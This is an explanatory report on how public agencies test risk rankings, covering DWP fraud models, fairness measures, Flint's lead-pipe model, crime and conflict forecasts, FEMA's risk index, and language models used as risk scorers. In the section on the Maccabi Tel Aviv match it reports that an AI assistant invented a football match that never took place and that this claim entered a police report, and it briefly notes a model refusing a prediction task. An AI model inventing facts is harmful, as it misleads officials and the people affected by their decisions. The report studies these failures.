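DWP published a fairness assessment in July 2025 covering the 2024–25 financial year, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, officials weigh the group results alongside the scale of the fraud, the safeguards, and the delay to payments that the model refers for checking. With this many advances, statistical significance is a poor guide. If the model referred 2.0% of one group and 2.1% of another, with half a million people in each, the difference would be highly significant but small. The size of a gap and its consequences for the people affected matter more.

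According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP acknowledged that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, then considered how often staff rejected an advance after a referral, which is a measure of precision. If this rate were equal for both groups, DWP would have the same defence as Northpointe, but it would still need to establish how many honest non-UK nationals had to wait longer for their money. Because staff decide which advances to reject, their biases could also make referrals of one group look more accurate than they are.

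The department has taken a useful precaution against this. According to its transparency record for the model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive high-risk referrals mixed with a control group, see no risk rating, and do not know whether the model made the referral. They therefore can't defer to the score, though they may still treat claimants differently for other reasons. If DWP draws the control group at random, it can also use the results to estimate false positive rates for each group of claimants.

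In 2026 the department confirmed a trial of another model, which helps choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will decide every case and that some of the selection criteria will stay confidential. The permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said existing equality standards would apply and the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Claimants still have to go through the review even though staff make the decision. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a critic of the plan, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

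The model needs to improve on both that figure and random selection. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports that in 2023 an MP asked why DWP was paying for targeted reviews when they found errors in 30% of claims, the same rate as random sampling. An official replied that AI could achieve a higher rate. Even if it does, the department will need to compare how the reviews that find no errors are distributed across groups, under both the old and new ways of choosing claims.

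### Smaller budgets and borderline cases

A budget cut can make treatment more unequal without changing any scores. Suppose the city's 10,000 buildings are split equally between East and West. East has 190 of the 200 high-rated buildings, and each district has 300 of the 600 medium-rated ones. Inspectors visit all the high-rated buildings before any medium-rated ones.

| Visits available | East buildings visited | West buildings visited | Absolute gap | Ratio |
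|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 340 (6.8%) | 160 (3.2%) | 3.6 points | 2.1 |
| 250 | 215 (4.3%) | 35 (0.7%) | 3.6 points | 6.1 |
| 200 | 190 (3.8%) | 10 (0.2%) | 3.6 points | 19 |

An official who looked only at the absolute gap would think nothing had changed. Moon and Guha argue that people waiting for a scarce good are more likely to notice the ratio. In this example, the ratio rises no higher than 19 if the budget falls further, because both districts have some high-rated buildings. If West had none, the ratio would rise without limit as the budget fell towards 200 visits. Moon and Guha's result about unlimited disparities therefore depends on one group being almost absent from the categories the agency serves first.

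Their own illustration, based on shelter data from a large North American city, is milder. They imagine that families get priority over single adults and that there is housing for 5% of people. Refugees then have a 5.5% chance of housing and non-refugees a 4.4% chance, a relative advantage of 26% when calculated from the unrounded figures. Dividing the housing 70:30 between families and single adults halves the advantage to 13%. Cutting the number of fraud investigations would mean fewer needless ones, but those that remained would be concentrated on whichever group dominates the top category. An agency can check for this by repeating its group tests at the budgets it expects to have.

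Remedies for borderline cases can also affect groups unequally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that withhold uncertain predictions from officials or show them with a warning. Groups with little data tend to get more uncertain predictions, so their members may face longer waits and more variable decisions. But entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is highest at a predicted risk of 50%, so a prediction of 45% counts as more uncertain than one of 15%, however much data the agency has about each person. Sargeant and colleagues prefer warnings to withholding, mainly on legal grounds, but say it is unclear whether warnings improve decisions in practice.

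### Choosing a criterion

The argument for equal precision is that a flag should be equally strong evidence whichever group a person belongs to. If 40% of flagged travellers from one group are carrying contraband and only 20% from another, officers are searching the second group on weaker evidence. But a tool with equal precision can still flag a large share of the harmless people in a group with a high base rate.

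Requiring equal false positive rates directly protects people who would be wrongly flagged, which matters most when a flag leads to detention or an accusation. It is hard to justify to a man who would have committed no crime that he is in jail because other people like him reoffend more often. However, an agency can meet this requirement by wrongly flagging more people in the group with the lower rate, which helps no one.

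The case for equal recall is stronger when a flag brings protection or help. A child in danger should have the same chance of being found whichever group the family belongs to, and an agency may reasonably accept some extra false alarms to achieve that.

Chouldechova considers equal flagging rates suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. They make more sense when an agency has good reason to think that a difference in recorded base rates comes from its own past enforcement. But the agency will flag some lower-risk people ahead of higher-risk ones if the difference turns out to be real.

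An agency can calculate Amsterdam's measure, the share of the whole group wrongly flagged, without knowing the outcomes of unflagged cases. But the measure can hide a severe burden on honest people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 50 members wrongly flagged, but the first group has 900 honest members and the second only 100. The measure is 5% for both, while an honest person's chance of being flagged is about 6% in the first group and 50% in the second.

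Since almost any ranking will look fair on some measure, an agency should choose its main fairness measure before it sees the results, and publish the full table for each group so that others can calculate the other measures. People who answer to the public should make that choice. Amsterdam's council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after officials had chosen the measure, tested the model against it and corrected the model to satisfy it.

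## How are rankings of places, buildings and hazards tested?

Governments also rank water pipes, street blocks, counties and classes of hazard. No one is accused of anything when a pipe is scored wrongly, and a crew can check the score by digging.

Some of these rankings are predictive, meaning they estimate the chance of an event or condition that someone can record, such as a burglary on a given block on a given night or a lead pipe under a lawn. Analysts can test them by comparing the estimates with what was recorded. Others are composite indices, which combine indicators such as flood losses, poverty and hospital beds using weights that people choose. Often no single event could prove a composite index right or wrong, so it needs different tests.

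### Flint's lead pipes

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the local river, and officials failed to treat it to prevent corrosion. Lead from the pipes contaminated the water. State and federal governments later provided more than $125 million to replace hazardous service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main, but nobody knew which homes had them. The city's records, kept on handwritten index cards and annotated maps, suggested that 40% of the first homes chosen for replacement had lead lines. Crews dug at 171 of those homes and found lead at 165.

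In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe the model they built to find the remaining hazardous lines. It used each property's age, value and location, the old records, and inspections of the pipes visible in basements. A machine-learning step estimated each home's probability of having a hazardous line. A second step adjusted for differences between voting precincts and pulled the estimate towards the city average where a precinct had few results.

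Training the model required verified pipes, and early digs were a poor sample because officials had picked homes that probably had lead, mostly in three neighbourhoods. A full excavation cost about $5,000 with a replacement and $2,500 if the pipe turned out to be copper. A hydrovac truck, which loosens soil with water and sucks it out, could expose a pipe for as little as $250, but it failed in 20% to 25% of attempts because of pavement. Officials let the researchers choose many of the hydrovac sites, who picked representative samples as well as homes of particular interest. In the full version of their method, each result updates the model. Inspectors visit homes with a risk near 70%, where an inspection is most informative, and replacement crews go to the homes with the highest risk.

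In a test on 1,606 homes, the model classified 91.6% correctly, compared with about 78% for simply calling every line hazardous. The AUC averaged 0.94. (The paper gives a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 27%, but its other figures fit only if the two are swapped.)

In 2017 crews in Flint dug at 8,833 homes and replaced hazardous pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate (precision) of 70%, according to MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*. The engineering firm AECOM then took over and stopped using the model. By mid-December 2018 it had explored 10,531 properties and found 1,567 lead pipes, or 15%, according to WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*. WIRED reported that AECOM's project lead told the city council his team had been offered only a "heat map" of likely locations. A court settlement in March 2019 required the city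 to resume using the model, according to BlueConduit, the developers' own company. The developers told MLive that the hit rate rose from 15% to 70% with the model in use.

The drop in 2018 doesn't cleanly measure the model's effect. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that their model had less influence on which homes got replacements than on which got hydrovac inspections. There were also fewer hazardous pipes left to find. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) counts 10,529 lead or galvanized lines replaced with federal money. If that is close to the city's total, crews had removed more than half of these lines by the end of 2017, and the hit rate would have fallen in 2018 however homes were chosen. Depletion can't explain a later recovery to 70%, but that figure comes from people who sell the model.

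The researchers also simulated their full method on homes where crews had already dug. It reached a hit rate of 98%, compared with the 81% that crews had achieved by September 2017, and cut the cost of each successful replacement by 10.7%. Most of those homes had hazardous lines, which made a high hit rate easier to reach. A second simulation covered the rest of the city and had similar results, but the researchers had to use the same data to assign pipe materials to those homes.

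### The pipes left in the ground

A hit rate covers only the homes where crews dig, so it doesn't show how many lead pipes remain elsewhere. Flint residents complained that crews dug up their neighbours' pipes and not their own, and the mayor had to answer them. A dig that finds copper is still useful to a family because it shows that their line is safe. A city that wants to give every household that assurance will accept a much lower hit rate than one that wants to remove the most lead per dollar.

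A regulation that the EPA finalised in October 2024 requires US water systems to replace lead lines and certain galvanized ones. They must also validate a subset of the lines they have listed as non-lead, unless the state grants a waiver. According to BlueConduit, they have until 2034 to complete this validation, and those that used a predictive model can apply for a waiver based on checks they made while building it. In draft guidance from April 2026, the EPA encouraged water systems to use predictive models, including AI, with their regulator's approval. One example it gave was a simple model based on inspecting a random sample of unknown lines. The EPA issued the final version in August, according to *EPA's new LCRI tips documents* (McGrath, 2026), published by BlueConduit.

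If a utility digs up 100 randomly chosen "non-lead" lines and finds no lead, it can be 95% confident only that less than about 3% of all its "non-lead" lines are lead. In a system with 10,000 such lines, up to 300 homes could still have lead pipes.

### Testing on districts left out

Abernethy and colleagues tested their model on a random quarter of the homes, which they had held back from training. Choosing test homes at random can make a ranking of places look better than it is, because neighbouring homes often have the same builder, age and pipes. For example, suppose builders used lead throughout half of a town's districts and copper throughout the rest. A model given only each home's district, and trained on half the homes in every district, will classify the other half perfectly. In a district missing from its training data, its predictions will be no better than chance.

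Spatial validation tests for this weakness. Analysts train the model on all districts but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each district. They may also exclude homes just across the boundary from the training data, so that the model can't learn from the test homes' immediate neighbors.

The right test depends on where the agency will use the ranking. By late 2017, Flint's crews were partly filling gaps between homes they had already checked, and testing on randomly chosen homes suits that task fairly well. In autumn 2016, when most results came from three neighbourhoods, a test that left out whole neighbourhoods would have been more informative. A utility that buys a model trained elsewhere needs a test that leaves out whole cities. With only ten districts, one unusual district can change the average a lot, so analysts should report each district's result.

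The researchers also tested the model in the order the work was done. Every two weeks, they retrained it and predicted the pipes at all the homes crews had not yet visited.

### Crime forecasts in Shreveport and Plainfield

A map of recent crimes is often a cheap alternative to a crime forecast. In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared the two in a randomised trial, which the research organisation RAND evaluated in 2014. The trial grouped six police districts into three pairs. In each pair, one district received maps of the blocks that a statistical model rated at higher risk of property crime, and the other targeted recent hot spots. Both had overtime money for special operations.

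CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a catalogue of policing studies, rates the trial as rigorous and its result as "No evidence of an effect". But a trial this small could have missed a real effect. There are only eight ways to assign three pairs, so even if the forecasts made no difference, the forecast district would do better in all three pairs one time in eight. Monthly crime counts add some information, though months from the same district are not independent. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) funded the trial, and its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends that both groups in later studies use the same tactics and level of effort. It also recommends checking how far the two kinds of map differ in practice, because a trial can't show whether forecasts help if both maps send officers to the same corners.

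Mohler, Short and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). In Los Angeles and Kent, England, their forecasts correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts' maps did. The research team included founders of PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021), which sold forecasting software.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) provided an outside check of Geolitica by comparing 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018 with crime reports. Plainfield police had bought the software but said they rarely if ever used it to direct patrols. This made the forecasts an accidental silent trial, because almost no patrols resulted that could deter the predicted crimes or add to the recorded ones. Each prediction named a type of crime, a police shift of just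 under 12 hours and a box about 500 feet across. The journalists used slightly larger boxes, which favoured the software.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Success rate (precision) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |

A crime is very unlikely in any one small box during any one shift, so it is fairer to compare the very low success rates with chance. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 of The Markup's boxes. Over 297 days, with two shifts' worth of time in each, the robbery and assault predictions covered about 2% of the possible combinations of box and shift and matched 14% of the crimes, roughly seven times as many as expected by chance. The burglary predictions covered nearly 4% and matched 7%, about twice as many as expected by chance.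 The Markup's description of the software as "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

Beating chance is easy, however, because crime is concentrated in a few places. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which 4.5% of blocks accounted for half of reported crime over 14 years. A fixed list of those blocks would have captured 11 times as much crime as the same number of blocks chosen at random, although researchers could identify them only in hindsight. The Markup did not test a simple hot-spot map of Plainfield, so its figures can't show whether the software improved on such a map. A police chief in Elgin, Illinois, whose department had dropped the software, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

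Geolitica planned to shut down at the end of 2023. Another company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, but told The Markup that it had not bought the source code for the prediction model. The Plainfield results are therefore weak evidence of that product's accuracy. Governments remain interested in crime prediction. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI-assisted map, due by 2030, of where crime is most likely in England and Wales. A useful evaluation would compare the new map with a plain map of last month's crimes.

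### Early warning of conflict

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo use ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, to forecast deaths in armed conflict, both by country and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Each month they publish forecasts for up to three years ahead, and anyone can later compare them with the deaths recorded in Uppsala's conflict database. Because the forecasts are public before the events, the researchers cannot drop inaccurate ones unnoticed.

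A forecaster can score well on average without warning of any new wars, because most wars continue from one month to the next. Suppose ten of 100 districts are at war. Next month nine of those wars continue, one ends, and one begins in another district. A forecaster who repeats this month's map has a precision and recall of 90%, but misses the only war that an aid agency didn't already know about. Evaluators therefore need a separate score for places that were at peace when the forecast came out. In this example that leaves 90 districts and one new war, so it could take years to collect enough cases to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

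### The National Risk Index

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) rates every county and census tract on 18 natural hazards in its National Risk Index. For each hazard, the calculation has two parts:

expected annual loss = exposure × annual frequency × historic loss ratio

risk = expected annual loss × f(social vulnerability ÷ community resilience)

Exposure is the dollar value of the buildings, people and crops that a hazard could affect, and the historic loss ratio is the share of that value typically lost in past events. Social vulnerability covers characteristics such as poverty, and community resilience combines 49 indicators of a place's ability to cope. The function f limits how much these social measures can change the result.

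FEMA tests the first part by comparing its estimates with documented average losses, according to *Disaster Risk* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The second part has no such test, because no disaster produces a recorded figure for "loss adjusted for vulnerability". It involves a judgement about whose losses matter more. There is a good case for making that judgement, since a flood that destroys cheap homes causes a small loss in dollars but may ruin the families who live in them. The choice of f determines how much weight vulnerability gets. If f ranges from 0.5 to 2, a county can rank as high as one with four times its expected loss. If f ranges from 0.8 to 1.25, the limit is about 1.6 times.

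A change of scale can matter just as much, as two hypothetical counties show.

| | Large county | Small county |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $50 million | $4 million |
| Value of f | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Risk | $45 million | $4.8 million |
| Risk per resident | $45 | $240 |

A large county can rank first on total risk while a small one ranks first on risk per resident. Both rankings are valid, but a grant programme will fund different places depending on which one it uses.

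Many other indices add weighted scores together. If one place scores 80 for losses and 40 for vulnerability, and another scores 50 and 90, equal weights put the second ahead by 70 to 60. The first moves ahead once losses carry more than 62.5% of the weight, and at 75% it leads by 70 to 60. A sensitivity analysis repeats this calculation for all places with a range of defensible weights and data sources, and shows how far each place moves. Like a rank interval, it shows which positions are secure, but it measures uncertainty from people's choices rather than from limited data.

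GAO found that FEMA had not done this consistently. In late 2025 FEMA replaced its source for social vulnerability, an index from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with a Census Bureau product that FEMA's own expert group had earlier judged unsuitable. Officials said the change would better align FEMA's index with the administration's priorities while still meeting the law's requirements. FEMA found that more than half of counties had different vulnerability values under the new source, but did not test how the change affected their overall risk scores. FEMA's parent department, Homeland Security, maintains that it did conduct a sensitivity analysis. It rejected GAO's recommendation to run such analyses consistently and publish the results, partly because it plans no further regular updates.

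The index remains in use. In December 2025 FEMA moved it into another online tool, the Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool. In May 2026 officials said they had no plan to update it, although they acknowledged a legal duty to review such products. Under a 2022 law, the ratings also help identify disaster resilience zones in the communities most at risk, so an untested change to the data could alter which places qualify.

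### Risk matrices

Planners often rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a label such as low, medium or high. In 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox proved that a matrix can put smaller risks above larger ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his example. Risk is frequency multiplied by severity, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and more severe events are rarer:

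frequency = z − severity.

In this example, z is 0.75 and the matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A hazard is low risk if both values are low, medium risk if only one is high, and high risk if both are high.

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |

Hazard B's risk is more than twice hazard A's, but B gets the lower rating. With these numbers, every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125 and every hazard rated low has a risk above 0.125. An official who used the matrix to choose between a medium and a low hazard would be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

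Real hazards may not be distributed in a way that makes a risk matrix rate smaller risks above larger ones. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data. Rarer infections tended to be more severe, but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. A reversal appeared only when they added hypothetical infections that fitted the pattern in the data. Even so, the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. The researchers recommend keeping matrices as one input to a decision. An agency with usable estimates of frequency and severity can avoid the reversal by multiplying them and ranking hazards by the result.

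Forecasters also use risk matrices to set the level of public weather and disaster warnings, often without an objective way to check the warnings afterwards. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes basing the levels on forecast probabilities and provides scoring rules that agencies could use to compare the warnings with what happened.

### High risk and high benefit

Even a correct ranking by risk doesn't tell a planner where money would prevent the most harm. That depends on

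benefit per dollar = (expected loss without the project − expected loss with it) ÷ cost.

A riverside district might lose an average of $10 million a year to floods, while a hillside district loses $4 million. A $20 million flood wall would save the riverside district $1 million a year. New culverts would save the hillside district the same amount for $2 million. The riverside district has the higher risk, but each dollar spent on the hillside would prevent ten times as much damage.

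The National Risk Index covers only the risk side of this comparison, and GAO found that FEMA gave planners too little guidance on using it to decide how to reduce risk. Another FEMA tool, Hazus, estimates the damage from particular earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. Officials in Lewis County, Washington, used it to model a major earthquake and identify projects such as strengthening buildings. Comparing modelled losses with and without a project gives the top line of the formula, but the accuracy of the result depends on the model's assumptions about how well the project will work.

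In Flint, a home's risk was a better guide to the benefit of acting, because replacing a lead pipe removes that source of lead. But the benefit also depended on who lived there. About a third of the city's homes were empty, and lead is especially dangerous to young children. In the first rounds of replacement, before the model guided any digging, officials gave priority to homes with high lead readings, pregnant women or children under six. A ranking that multiplied the chance of a lead pipe by the number of young children drinking the water would have ordered many homes differently from the model.

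## What changes when a language model writes the risk assessment?

A formula or a fitted model calculates a number from a fixed list of inputs, whereas a language model takes text and returns text. An official gives the language model a prompt containing instructions and often documents from the case file. The model then generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probability of each possible next token given the text so far and picking one. The reply may be a narrative, a category such as "high", or a percentage. The rating reflects the outcomes of the agency's past cases only if the agency trains the model on those outcomes or includes some in the prompt.

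### How a prompt becomes a score

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) describes one way to get a risk score from a language model. The prompt states which population a person belongs to, lists the person's recorded features in short sentences, and ends with a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person's income was below $50,000 (A) or above it (B). The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. If the model assigns 0.30 to A, 0.60 to B and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens, the score for B is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 67%. The prompt has to name the population because people with the same features can face different risks in different places.

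An analyst can also ask the model to write a percentage. The two methods can give different scores for the same person. Some commercial models don't return token probabilities, so the analyst can use only the written percentage.

To get a ranking, an agency can have the model score each case separately, put a whole list in order, or compare cases two at a time, with the results then combined. Comparing pairs keeps each question simple, but 500 buildings make 124,750 pairs.

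### The match that never took place

A written assessment may contain factual errors. In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police assessed the risk of a football match between Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, and Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel. It briefed Birmingham's safety advisory group, which the city council convenes for advice on event safety. The dates below come mainly from Cooke's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter the chief inspector of constabulary sent to the home secretary on 14 January.

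| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | The force holds a video meeting with Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally, without material inaccuracy apart from one discrepancy about burned flags |
| 10 October | A police commander's letter to the group's chair contains inaccurate statements about Amsterdam |
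| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises that Maccabi fans should get no tickets |
| 24 October | The group meets to reconsider, with a written police report that cites a match between West Ham and Maccabi in November 2023 |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi without away fans |

The match between West Ham and Maccabi never took place. One interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

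The group did not have the report with the invented match when it gave its advice on 16 October. Cooke found that the oral briefing that day did not repeat the errors in the written documents, though he thought the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they made their recommendation. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, adds that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. The group's chair therefore received some AI-generated claims before the advice, but not the invented match. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the ban, which is misleading if it refers to the invented match.

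Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only one, the nonexistent match, to AI. The report stated that 5,000 officers had policed the Amsterdam match. The force's own records put the number at about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors that it was 1,200 and that the 5,000 figure referred to a match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later told MPs that the 5,000 was a "professional assumption". The report also stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. According to Dutch police, one person went into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief, had influenced both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it worded them. This bias makes a false AI search result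 especially dangerous when it supports what an organisation already believes.

Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the match had come from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January and retired that month. The Home Affairs Committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told Guildford about it before his 6 January evidence. The committee therefore could not conclude that he had intentionally misled MPs. But others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticised him for failing to find out after MPs first asked in December. It also criticised the advisory group for accepting the recommendation with too little challenge.

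The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), is still investigating. In August, it announced that it had notified Guildford, three officers and a staff member that it was examining their conduct (IOPC, 2026). It sees indications that Guildford, the staff member and one of the three officers may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

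### Tracing each claim to a source

An agency can catch invented facts by splitting an assessment into factual claims, linking each one to a passage in a document, and having someone other than the writer read that passage. A fixture list would have quickly shown that the West Ham match was invented. The error about the 5,000 officers would have been harder to catch, because the number did come up in a conversation with the Dutch police and the assessment misstated only what it meant. A reviewer who checked only that a source existed would have missed the error. Nobody had recorded the conversation, and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after turning them into an email.

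Every claim that supports the rating needs checking, because a sample can miss invented ones. If a report makes 60 claims and two are invented, an editor who checks ten at random will miss both about 69% of the time. Checking every supporting claim uses up some of the time the model saved.

Tracing a report's claims to their sources can't reveal what the report leaves out. West Midlands Police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but its evidence to the advisory group concentrated on the risk from Maccabi fans. An assessment can be lopsided even if every sentence in it is true, so a second reader has to search for evidence against the conclusion as well as check the evidence for it. The force had a structure for validating intelligence, but Cooke found that some of the material in the report never went through it, and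 that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

False claims can also spread from one tool to another. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that agencies may chain tools together, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next and eventually affects decisions about a prisoner's category or parole. If the link to the original source is lost, an official who later finds the claim in a police file will have no reason to suspect that a language model made it up.

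### The same file, a different answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt about the same file, because it usually picks its tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questionnaires that homelessness services in St. Louis had collected between 2021 and 2024. Several models compared a random 40% of all possible pairs of households, and an algorithm turned their answers into rankings. The rankings were extremely inconsistent between runs, between models, and with the official vulnerability scores. The official scores were poor predictors of which households caseworkers had prioritised, and the models' rankings were worse. But when the models chose between households in ten pairs from an earlier experiment, their choices broadly resembled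 those of ordinary people. A demonstration using a few pairs like these could have led an agency to trust the models' full rankings, even though they were unreliable.

A follow-up by the same team measures two kinds of inconsistency. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, first count contradictions within a single run, where the model puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. If case i wins sᵢ of its comparisons in a list of n cases, the number of contradictory triples is

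T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ, where T is the number of contradictions and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. Tₘₐₓ is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of cases and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. Suppose a model compares five households. The first beats the other four, the second beats the remaining three, and those three form a circle in which each beats one and loses to one. The numbers of wins are 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, so T is 10 − 9 = 1. Tₘₐₓ is 5, and the coefficient is 0.8. The comparisons give no basis for ordering the last three households, so their places depend on how the software breaks the circle. On a long list, deciding every pair by coin toss would give a coefficient close to 0.

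Changes between runs need a different measure, Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

If two runs agree on eight of the ten pairs of households, tau is 0.6.

A model that shuffled the households at random and then answered every question according to that order would never contradict itself, but its next ranking would be completely different. A model can also contradict itself and still produce similar rankings each time. In tests on homelessness and emergency-room records, Llama models contradicted themselves least, Qwen models gave the most stable rankings, and DeepSeek models often fell in between. An agency that measured only one kind of consistency could therefore pick the wrong model. Neither measure can detect a model that is biased in the same way every time.

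The simplest test of a language model's consistency, as with two inspectors' answers, is to count the cases that cross the cut-off between runs. If the city ran its model twice and the two lists of 500 buildings had 430 in common, 70 of its inspections would depend on which run it used.

Most of the recent data on how consistently models judge the same item more than once comes from grading tasks, not risk assessment. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna judged 82 items twice and reached the same verdict on 71 of them (87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 92%). Jev, a decision model in the same study, was more consistent. Over five passes, it changed its verdict on about 3% of the items in one set of graded answers, and every item that changed had an average probability between 40% and 60%. If risk ratings behave similarly, an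 agency should concentrate its repeat runs on cases near the cut-off.

Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that a model's ratings are correct. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had four models rate how well chatbots handled conversations about suicide. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, each model agreed with itself over five runs at 0.92 or higher, but agreement between the four models was only 0.78, so at least some of them were consistently giving wrong ratings. Lowering the temperature to zero also makes a model's answers more repeatable without making them more accurate.

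### Wording and order

A small change in the prompt can shift the scores, even if the change looks like an improvement. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a system that answers a question only when the model's uncertainty is below a cut-off, which the researchers had set to keep the error rate within 10%. The error rate was 7.8% when they rephrased the prompt in formal language, but 20.3% when they asked the model to reason step by step. Resetting the cut-off for the step-by-step prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered considerably fewer questions. A cut-off on a risk score could fail in the same way, although the questions in this study were not about risk.

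An instruction meant to make a model fairer can also backfire. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, asked three models to predict reoffending by 1,000 Florida defendants. In some settings, telling the models to ignore protected characteristics and treat discrimination as illegal caused a collapse in the number of people they predicted would reoffend. Adding a photograph changed the predictions whatever the picture showed, and GPT-4o usually refused to answer at all until the researchers told it that it was a judge. (An agency needs a rule for refusals too, because a case without a score has no place in a ranking.)

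*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that agencies could copy. Its prompt gives rules for rating a borrower. For example, debt payments between 30% and 50% of income, or one missed payment, mean medium risk. The paper's sample borrower is a medium risk under these rules. The researchers vary the question and the temperature, and record how often the model answers low, medium or high. An agency can run the same test with its own rules and a few dozen files whose correct category nobody disputes, and a model that fails is not ready for difficult files.

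*Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes earlier work suggesting that averaging scores over several versions of a prompt can make them steadier. The average is still wrong if all the versions bias the score in the same direction. Averaging also doesn't help if each caseworker types a different question, since two people with identical files may then get different scores depending on which caseworker handled their file. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* notes that developers often build the prompt into the tool so that users cannot change it.

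The order in which a prompt lists the cases also affects models' answers. To test a ranked list, the agency can shuffle the cases and run it again. To test pairs, it can ask the model about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Suppose the model chooses the first-listed building 60% of the time. If order made no difference, that figure would be 50%, because each building in a pair comes first once. So in at least one pair in five, the model must have chosen whichever building came first both times. The agency can treat those pairs as ties or send them to an inspector.

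These tests cost much less than the equivalent tests on staff. Running 500 files through four versions of a prompt five times each takes 10,000 requests. Few agencies could ask their caseworkers for that many assessments, and boredom or memory of earlier answers could affect the caseworkers' results but not the computer's.

### Stated probabilities and real outcomes

A model that passes all of these tests may still predict badly. Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on five tasks based on US census data, such as predicting whether a person's income exceeded a threshold. The scores taken from multiple-choice answers ranked people well but were poorly calibrated. Models with only their initial training on text were too unsure, while those further trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, were too confident. Asking the instruction-trained models to state a number instead improved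 calibration a lot but made the ranking slightly worse.

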